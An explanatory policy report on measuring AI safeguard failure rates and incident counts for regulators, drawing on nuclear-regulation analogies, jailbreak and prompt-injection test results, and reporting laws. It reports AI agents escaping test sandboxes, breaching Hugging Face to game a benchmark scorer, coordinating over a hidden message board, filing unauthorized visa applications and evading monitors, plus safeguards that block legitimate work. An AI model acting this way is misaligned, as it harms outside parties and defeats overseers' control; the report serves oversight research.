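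Engineers can therefore calculate the risk in stages. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. An *event tree* starts with a disturbance and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts then estimate the probability of each branch and combine these probabilities.

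*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that an engineer can calculate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network has no such parts. Its behavior can change with further training, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper compares assessing its risk to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

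Assessors using the substitute method start with a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible paths forward from these features to a harm, and backward from the harm. They then assign the harm's likelihood and severity to broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

Another option is a *Bayesian network*, a model that represents how the probability of one event depends on others. For example, a filter might miss 10% of attacks, and a monitor might normally miss 5% of those that get past the filter. If the two fail independently, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attacks succeed. But if a fifth of the attacks that get past the filter are designed to fool both, and the monitor misses 60% of those, the success rate is 0.10 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 1.6%, more than three times as high. A Bayesian network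 can represent that dependence, and analysts can update it after new tests or incidents.

The calculation depends on its inputs, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts find it difficult to supply well-calibrated ones. After a workshop with 22 specialists, they found no consensus on the best current method. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they are a poor basis for a threshold. The risk could stay within a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year even if a company's safeguard failure rate doubled. For now, these models can help a regulator choose which functions need an indicator, but they can't justify a threshold as specific as the NRC's Yellow threshold for scrams.

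## Safeguard failure rates

The safeguard failure rate is the share of harmful attempts that a company's safeguards do not stop. Campos and colleagues would call it a key control indicator. A regulator can measure it without first modeling every path from a fault to a catastrophe. Developers already publish similar figures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures correspond to failure rates of 8.5% and 41%.

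The 8.5% comes from jailbreak tests that use deliberately difficult prompts and leave out the filters that protect the finished product, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The share of criminals who get hacking help from Astra in real use could therefore be much lower. It could also be higher if attackers found a method that the tests did not include.

### Four measures of the same safeguards

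At least four different measures could appear in a filing under the name "safeguard performance":

- **Fixed-set failure rate** = test attempts that obtained harmful help ÷ all attempts in the test set.
- **Expert effort** = hours that skilled testers work before they find a general bypass, meaning one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.
- **Live failure rate** = harmful requests missed ÷ (harmful requests missed + harmful requests stopped).
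- **Wrongful refusal rate** = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests.

A company has to estimate how many harmful requests its safeguards miss in live traffic, because it doesn't notice those requests when they happen. To do so, it has to review a random sample of the conversations that the safeguards let through, and multiply the share of misses by the total number let through.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 difficult test prompts, and its model gives harmful help on 40 of them. Its testers take six hours to find a general bypass. For simplicity, assume each conversation contains one request. Over the quarter, the safeguards let through 10 million conversations. Reviewers read 10,000 of them and find two (0.02%) in which the model gave harmful help, which suggests about 2,000 misses across all 10 million. The safeguards correctly stopped 18,000 harmful requests and refused 50,000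 harmless ones.

| Measure | Result | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set failure rate | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% | Difficulty of the prompts |
| Expert effort | 6 hours | The testers' skill and tools |
| Live failure rate | 2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10% | Who attacks the system, and how |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 50,000 ÷ about 10 million = 0.5% | Strictness of the safeguards |

All four results can be correct. The fixed set contains only attacks that its designers thought of, while the experts keep adapting until something works. Once the experts find a general bypass, the safeguards may fail on close to 100% of their attempts. If the bypass spreads online, the failure rate in live use will rise even though the company has changed nothing and still scores 4% on its test set.

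A company would probably most like to publish the 0.02% figure, but it isn't the live failure rate, because its denominator consists almost entirely of harmless requests, such as those for recipes or help with spreadsheets. A second company with the same traffic and the same 2,000 misses might have stopped only 500 harmful requests. It would also report 0.02%, even though its safeguards had missed 80% of harmful requests instead of 10%.

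The company can't use its total number of refusals as the number of harmful requests it stopped. In the example, almost three-quarters of the 68,000 requests it refused were harmless. Reviewers therefore need a second sample, drawn from the refusals, to estimate how many harmful and how many harmless requests the company refused. A regulator needs the number of harmless refusals because a company could achieve a failure rate of zero by refusing everything.

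### How much a small sample can show

A company that tests a safeguard with 3,000 harmful requests and sees no failures might report a failure rate of 0%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The company can therefore rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% remains possible and would mean 1,000 failures per million harmful requests. Dividing three by the number of tests gives this upper limit approximately, so the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out rates above 0.01%.

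Safeguard tests also have to be independent of one another and resemble the attacks that the company wants to draw conclusions about. Rewording 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 tests, but safeguards that recognize one version of a prompt will probably recognize most of the others. The effective sample size could be closer to 30, in which case the true failure rate could be almost 10% even if the safeguards blocked every prompt.

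The live sample is similarly imprecise. Two misses in 10,000 conversations give an estimate of 0.02%, with a 95% interval from about 0.002% to 0.07%. In the example above, the company could have missed between about 240 and 7,200 harmful requests. Since it stopped 18,000, its live failure rate could be between 1% and 29%.

A regulator would also struggle to see a trend. If reviewers found two misses in one quarter and four in the next, the rate would appear to double, but random variation could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 0.02% to 0.04%, the company would have to review roughly 115,000 conversations each quarter. Few companies would assign people to read that many, so an automated grader would have to review most of them.

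An automated grader introduces its own errors. Suppose a sample of 10,000 conversations contains two real safeguard failures. A grader that caught both but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would also produce about ten false alarms. People could check those 12 cases in an afternoon. Failures that the grader overlooks are harder to find, and the company would have to estimate their number by planting known examples. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing automated graders, which a regulator could use as a starting point.

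Developers and the regulator would also need to agree on what counts as one failure. OpenAI is less concerned about a single biology answer that gets past one layer of defense, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Counting answers could therefore exaggerate the danger. But OpenAI notes that in hacking, a user can build a harmful project from steps that are each permissible, spread across sessions and accounts. A reviewer who read each conversation separately might find no failure. A company could report both failed requests and the number of accounts that obtained harmful help, although the second figure would miss people who divided their work among several accounts.

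### Developers' published tests

OpenAI's static jailbreak tests for Astra cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Automated attackers wrote the prompts with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so comparing Astra with those models favors Astra. OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to test whether Astra's training had prepared it only for familiar attacks. This is a good precaution, but it doesn't make the older models' results a fair baseline.

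A reported failure rate depends as much on the number of attempts as on the choice of prompts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks to measure *indirect prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document try to redirect an agent toward a harmful action such as stealing data. With Astra's safeguards switched on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. This conversion is rough because some scenarios are easier to attack than others, but it shows how a company could choose between two very different headline figures for the same safeguards.

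In OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged over individual queries, up from 96.23%. The resulting failure rate of 0.21% is not directly comparable with Gray Swan's 8.5%, because the attacks, the settings and the unit of counting all differ.

OpenAI warns in the system card that the error rates in its production benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because it built the benchmarks from conversations that earlier models handled badly. It also says that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It retired two older injection tests because recent models had almost stopped failing them. These decisions are sensible for a company that wants to find its newest model's remaining weaknesses, but they mean that a regulator can't use the published numbers to track even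 one company over time.

Anthropic has published results on three of the four measures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that screen both a user's request and the model's answer. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model with filters. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

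For the expert measure, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single method to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the filters they tested were an earlier version that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week in February 2025, one participant found a general bypass. A filing that combined the 3,000 hours with the 0.38-point refusal figure would be misleading, because the two results come from different versions of the filters.

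The result of a bounty is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort people put into claiming it. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, which offered $25,000 for the first general bypass that worked on five biology questions. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, and covered the Codex desktop application. If nobody claimed such a prize, the safeguards might be strong, or few capable people might have tried. The company would need to report how many people took part and for how long, and the result would still apply to only one of its products.

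Less evidence has been published on wrongful refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones. But it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The refusal test covers the model's answers, but many of these interruptions come from the monitors around it, so a regulator that received only the refusal rate would miss much of the disruption to customers.

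Companies must also decide which requests are harmless. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions, when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. A vaccine researcher might call some of those refusals wrongful, while a biosecurity official might want all of them. Two companies with equally accurate safeguards could therefore report different wrongful refusal rates because they classify different requests as harmless.

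### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI's work is the closest thing to a common measurement because it has reported the expert effort needed to bypass several companies' safeguards. When AISI published its trends report in December 2025, its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, had found a general bypass in every system it had tested. The forbidden information obtained through these bypasses was almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

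AISI measured how long an expert took to find a general bypass of the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes for the older system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer system, which required a new method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That fairly describes the effort, but it doesn't mean that 40 times fewer harmful requests succeed, since AISI found that the two bypasses performed similarly once its experts had them.

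AISI's comparison rests on two searches, and luck affects how long a search takes. If bypasses were found at random at a constant average rate, a single success after seven hours would be compatible with an average search time of about 2 to 280 hours. A success after 10 minutes would be compatible with averages of up to about six and a half hours, so the two ranges overlap. AISI's conclusion is still convincing, mainly because the newer system had no known weakness that the expert could reuse. For a routine indicator, though, a regulator should ask several teams to search separately and report the median time. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours, the company should report "more than 40 hours" instead of leaving the result out.

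Biology is one of the best-defended domains, so the increase is weak evidence about the others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model whose safeguards took about five hours to bypass for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found large differences between companies. Some recent systems failed against basic, widely available attacks, while others took many hours of specialist work to bypass. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect.

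In data from a public attack competition, more capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attacks, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses, which supports using the failure rate as an indicator of a company's conduct.

Later results show that strong protection in one domain does not ensure it in another. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's bypass of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration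 problem prevented AISI from verifying the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and AISI had no comparable figure for the new ones.

The number of expert hours needed to find a bypass has two further weaknesses as an indicator. First, it can fall because tools improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces general bypasses against the best-defended systems, so a team with it might need far fewer hours than a team did in 2025. Second, expert hours don't measure what a less skilled attacker could do. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, and warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for the person who asked.

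Simple counts of weaknesses are even less useful. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, which could mean that the safeguards were poor or that the testers were thorough.

### How the NRC scores emergency drills

Reactor operators face a similar problem with emergencies, which are too rare to show whether staff would respond well. The NRC therefore scores them mainly on simulated ones. In a drill, staff must classify the emergency, notify outside authorities and recommend how to protect the public. The indicator is:

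value = timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations in the last eight quarters ÷ all opportunities to make them × 100

The NRC rates a plant White below 90% and Yellow below 70%. It set no Red threshold because it thought inspectors should judge performance that poor.

The agency based the 90% threshold on inspection reports from 1994 to 1997. Its staff assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities, and that anything inspectors had not criticized had gone well. On those assumptions they counted 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. They took the square root of the average success rate to get a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, subtracted it to reach about 87%, and rounded up to 90%.

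The NRC acknowledges that this was not rigorous. It expected a typical plant to have about 120 opportunities over two years, for which the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, not 9.7. A plant with the average failure rate would have about four failures in 120 opportunities and would need 13 to turn White. The threshold would therefore rarely penalize such a plant for bad luck, but the plant's failure rate could double without crossing it. A panel of NRC, state and industry experts nevertheless considered 90% a high standard that left operators enough flexibility.

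The NRC originally planned separate indicators for classification, notification and recommendations. It combined them because 60 opportunities a year would be too few for three indicators, with only about five for recommendations. Developers can run thousands of AI tests at low cost, so a regulator has less reason to combine biology and cybersecurity results, and averaging them could hide a gap like the one AISI found.

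A plant operator can improve its result on the drill indicator by holding more drills. If staff fail 13 times in 120 opportunities, the plant is White at 89.2%. If the operator then adds 20 successes, the result rises to 90.7% and the plant returns to Green. Some NRC staff worried about this and discussed limiting the number of opportunities, but the agency decided to allow it because extra drills make staff more proficient, which is the purpose of the program. The same rule would work badly for AI safeguards, because a company that added 1,000 easy prompts to its test set would lower its failure rate without making the product any safer.

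### Why the NRC also counts participation

A high drill score could come from a few well-prepared people. The rules did not require operators to rotate staff, so the same team could take part every year and go through numerous "dress rehearsals" before anyone scored it. The NRC therefore added a second indicator:

value = key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the last eight quarters ÷ all key emergency staff × 100

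A plant's rating drops to White when participation falls below 80% and to Yellow below 60%. A drill counts toward participation only if its results also count toward the performance score, so an operator can't raise its participation with ungraded practice sessions. When a plant is Green on both indicators, the NRC can say that at least 80% of the key staff take part and that they succeed at least 90% of the time.

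Industry representatives objected that the participation indicator measured activity instead of results, that no regulation required it, and that it penalized plants with more emergency staff than required. The NRC responded by counting only key positions and setting a generous threshold, which some of its own inspectors considered too generous to be meaningful. It had no comparable historical data, so it agreed to test the threshold in the pilot program.

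An AI company can make its safeguards look more reliable than they are by training a model on prompts like those in the test, or by testing only its best-protected product. To show how much of its service the test applies to, the company could also report *coverage*, the share of customer requests that go to products whose current safeguards have been tested. Suppose a company's chat application fails 1% of tests and handles 60% of its requests, while the other 40% come through an API that nobody has tested. The company should report a failure rate of 1% and coverage of 60%. Without the coverage figure, a regulator might assume that the 1% applied to all the company's products.

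### A common test run by an outside body

The NRC rejected another possible indicator, the number of drill objectives met, because each site wrote its own objectives and judged for itself whether it had met them. Most published safeguard tests have the same flaw, because the developer chooses the prompts, the grader and the number of attempts. If an outside body ran a common test set, developers would no longer make those choices. Concordia AI already does this on a small scale by applying the same 31 jailbreak methods to many models.

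The outside body would run the test through ordinary customer accounts, with all the product's safeguards switched on, and keep most of the prompts secret so that companies couldn't train on them. It would also need to replace some prompts each quarter as attackers developed new methods. If it replaced them all at once, nobody could tell whether a change in the score came from the safeguards or the new prompts. It could keep, say, a third of the old prompts for several quarters to measure the trend, and use the new ones to test whether the safeguards coped with unfamiliar attacks.

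A regulator would need to compare named companies on the same test, although it might keep detailed results confidential so that attackers don't learn which product is weakest. AISI has much of the expertise for this and has published evaluations of named models such as GPT-5.5, but its trends report covers broad trends and is not meant to compare specific models or developers. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system. That could help companies describe the severity of a bypass in the same way, but it wouldn't ensure that every company had searched equally hard for bypasses.

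The outside test wouldn't measure live traffic, because only the company can sample its customers' conversations, and privacy rules or contracts may restrict even that. Checking whether an agent stays within its assigned scope would require a separate test, because an agent can exceed that scope without any malicious user. The outside test would probably also contain fewer inventive attacks than a determined expert could produce.

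An outside body could report the failure rate on a fixed test set, coverage, and the rate of wrongful refusals on a common set of harmless requests every quarter. Companies could also report failures in live use quarterly, with an auditor checking the samples, but the uncertainty intervals would often be too wide to rank one company against another. Expert searches for failures cost more and produce fewer results, so it would make sense to require them for each major model and after any substantial change to its safeguards.

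For any of these figures to be comparable, the filing rules would have to fix six things:

| Item | Evidence that it changes the result | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm domain | AISI needed about five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harms on one model | Report each domain separately |
| Attacker skill | An 8.5% chance of success over 15 attempts could be about 0.6% for one | Set the number of attempts, and the experience, tools and hours of any expert team |
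| Access level | OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and gives approved defenders wider access | Test ordinary accounts on every product; report approved users separately |
| Model version | Anthropic's strongest bounty result came from filters too strict for practical use | Record the exact model, filters and settings; test again after a substantial change |
| Grader | False alarms at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would outnumber two real misses in 10,000 conversations | Use one grader and one definition of harmful help; have people check a sample |
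| Sample size | Two misses in 10,000 are compatible with rates from 0.002% to 0.07% | Report the counts and the interval along with the percentage |

A developer might report that a named model version, accessed through an ordinary API account, gave useful hacking help in 12 of 3,000 test scenarios, with up to 15 attempts at each. The failure rate would be 0.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0.2% to 0.7%. If another developer reported 2% on the same test, the regulator would have good reason to ask why its safeguards had failed five times as often.

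## Counts of serious incidents and near misses

A regulator can order a safeguard test at any time, but it has to wait for incidents to happen. The number it hears about depends first on what the law requires companies to report.

### What the laws require companies to report

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four kinds of event:

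1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

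Only the fourth can apply before any harm has occurred. The statute lists a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as one possible cause of catastrophe, but the attack must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

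New York's amended RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition but allows only 72 hours for reporting. The bill the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped that wording when it aligned its act with California's.

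The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. Cybersecurity breaches presumably have an earlier deadline than deaths because they may still be spreading.

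All these clocks start when the company learns of the event, so a company that never notices an incident misses no deadline.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. METR, which tests AI models and investigated the breach, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

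Accounts of the attack's purpose differ slightly. Tom's Hardware reports that the models were looking for the benchmark's answers, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, traced the behavior to OpenAI's training, which had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. They had been leaving each other messages since May.

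OpenAI's report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20. Sam Altman called the attack the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, according to the Axios report *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026).

According to GovAI, California officials nevertheless placed the incident below the state's reporting threshold, and the wording of SB 53 explains why. Nobody reported a death or an injury, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, because the agents used a hidden channel to coordinate. To apply it, an official would have to decide that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's controls and that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and both points are arguable.

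OpenAI did notify EU authorities, and the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches would plausibly cover the attack. The same event could therefore be counted in the EU but not in California. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly anonymized summary of critical safety incidents. Under the officials' interpretation, the summary would omit this attack, even though Altman considered it his company's worst breach.

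If the breach had met every definition, and each reporting period had started on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23 under New York's rule, July 25 under the EU Code and August 4 under California's rule. Even the earliest of these dates is ten days after the attack ended.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The US federal government had no comparable reporting rule for AI developers in July. On October 4 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm.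 It called the process "not optional". The full statement is in Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

The statement does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name a penalty. It relies on a memorandum of understanding with the companies instead of a statute. On October 17, Clayton said the force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The demand therefore looks more like strong political pressure than a legal duty, although the difference may matter little to a company that depends on government goodwill.

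Hoefer writes that at its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing the reporting process. The White House wants "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to finish, so its recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027.

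The next day three agencies published a more precise definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence; and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists examples that involve no hacking, such as contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

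A control *near miss* is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies invite companies to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public about them as early as feasible where appropriate.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as through prompt injection. Suppose a company's agents follow hidden malicious instructions 50 times in a quarter and exceed their scope unprompted five times. The company has five control incidents under the agencies' definition, but Michael's process might count all 55, since the White House also wants to hear about hacks and jailbreaks. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security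 firm Mitiga objects to the exclusion and adds that the practices address developers and possibly deployers, but not the organizations whose systems the agents enter. The exclusion still helps with diagnosis, because an injected instruction and a badly trained agent need different fixes. An indicator could keep the distinction by counting both kinds separately.

| Regime | What a developer reports | Deadline | The Hugging Face breach |
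|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Below the threshold, officials said |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Probably below the threshold |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, by type | OpenAI notified the EU |
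| Super Intelligence Force | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | Would count |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Would count as a control incident |

The federal definitions are still changing. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response. It is considering one part for cyberattacks that involve AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans to study what technical evidence an incident report should contain.

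### Why a count can rise when the danger does not

Even under a fixed law, four quantities determine how many incidents a company reports:

reported incidents = agent-hours × true incidents per agent-hour × share detected × share that the definition covers

An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. A regulator most wants to know the second quantity, but the company can't observe it directly. In the invented example below, that quantity stays the same while the reported count triples.

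| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| True incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Share detected | 40% | 60% |
| Share that the definition covers | 50% | 67% |
| **Reported incidents** | **20** | **60** |

The company used its agents more, improved its monitoring and adopted a wider definition. The public faces somewhat more danger, with 150 incidents instead of 100, but far less than three times as much. Each hour of an agent's work is as safe as before.

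Anthropic's October disclosures show how much an incident count can depend on how widely a company searches. The company began reviewing old transcripts in July 2026, starting with its cybersecurity tests, and later extended the review to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it first looked for cases as severe as those it had reported over the summer, found none, and then broadened the search to less severe cases. The visa applications came to light in late September, months after the model had filed most or all of them. If incidents were charted by disclosure date, Anthropic's agents would appear to have gotten worse in October only because the company had searched more thoroughly. Companies should therefore assign each incident to the quarter in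 which it happened and revise earlier quarters when they find more.

Differences in detection rates also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each run 400,000 agent-hours in a quarter and each has 100 incidents. One detects 30 of them and the other detects 90.

| | Weak monitoring | Strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Reported incidents | 30 | 90 |
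| Reported rate per 1,000 agent-hours | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Incidents nobody at the company knows about | 70 | 10 |

The second firm appears three times as dangerous, although it is better able to learn from its failures. If 50 reported incidents triggered a closer inspection, the regulator would inspect the wrong firm. The first firm could also avoid inspection next quarter by not improving its monitoring.

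In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and that transparency will be unreliable without standards for AI incident reports. They suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, in which case even a well-run search might miss the most important cases.

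### Tens of thousands, or about thirty

Mills reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to evade monitors. Mills's sources said the total could grow much larger.

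The number is less alarming than it sounds because the incidents varied in severity, failed attempts were also counted, and most incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. According to its system card, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test in which the task was impossible without escaping. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage produces a large total. If 3% of 500,000 runs contained a problematic step, one company would have 15,000 incidents.

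Other counts from roughly the same months are far lower. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October. The article's own tally of lab reports and documented cases exceeds 80.

| Rule for counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Any problematic step in testing or real use, including failed attempts | Tens of thousands |
| Cases in lab reports and other documents, by one author's tally | More than 80 |
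| Accounts that the four companies disclosed | About 30 |
| Those that reached an outside party | About half |

These figures cover different companies and periods, and the first comes from unnamed sources, so ratios between rows aren't reliable. Still, the highest count is hundreds of times the lowest, mostly because of differences in the severity cut-off. A regulator that asked only for "the number of incidents" could receive 12,000 from one company and three from another, even if both answered honestly.

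### Severity classes and near misses

Severity classes would let a company report the minor cases without burying the grave ones. The federal practices already recommend severity scoring, and the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. A simple scale could follow how far an event got:

| Class | Event | Example |
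|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death, serious injury or catastrophic damage | The main concern of SB 53 |
| 2 | An agent compromises an outsider's system | The Hugging Face breach |
| 3 | An agent acts on an outsider's system without permission but doesn't compromise it | The visa applications |
| 4 | An agent exceeds its scope but stays inside the company's systems | An escape to another test machine |
| Near miss | A control stops the attempt | A blocked escape from a sandbox |

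The outcome of an incident depends partly on luck. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and a spam filter on the website caught it before any detective read it. Scoring incidents by the harm they could have caused would reflect the danger better, but reviewers would disagree about the scores more often. The actual outcome is a safer basis for a count that must be comparable across companies, and a written report can explain how much worse the event might have been.

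The higher classes will contain very few events. If a company's true average is two Class 2 incidents a quarter, it will report four or more in about one in seven quarters by chance. A regulator learns more by investigating each of these events than by plotting them. Near misses are numerous enough to show a trend, which is the main statistical reason to collect them. The NRC's precursor program uses less serious nuclear events in a similar way. However, near misses are also the easiest events for a company to overlook or reclassify.

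The agencies' phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves a lot of room for reclassification. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a different test. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", which is a safety case limited to extreme threats. Any later event that weakened one of its claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours. This test would count a failed safeguard as an incident before anyone suffered harm, and it would settle many disputes in advance.

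If Ortega's test were used to count incidents, though, it would penalize developers for ambitious claims. If a monitor's catch rate fell to 97% of violations, a developer that had promised 99% would have an incident, while one that had promised 90% would not. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed models, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use.

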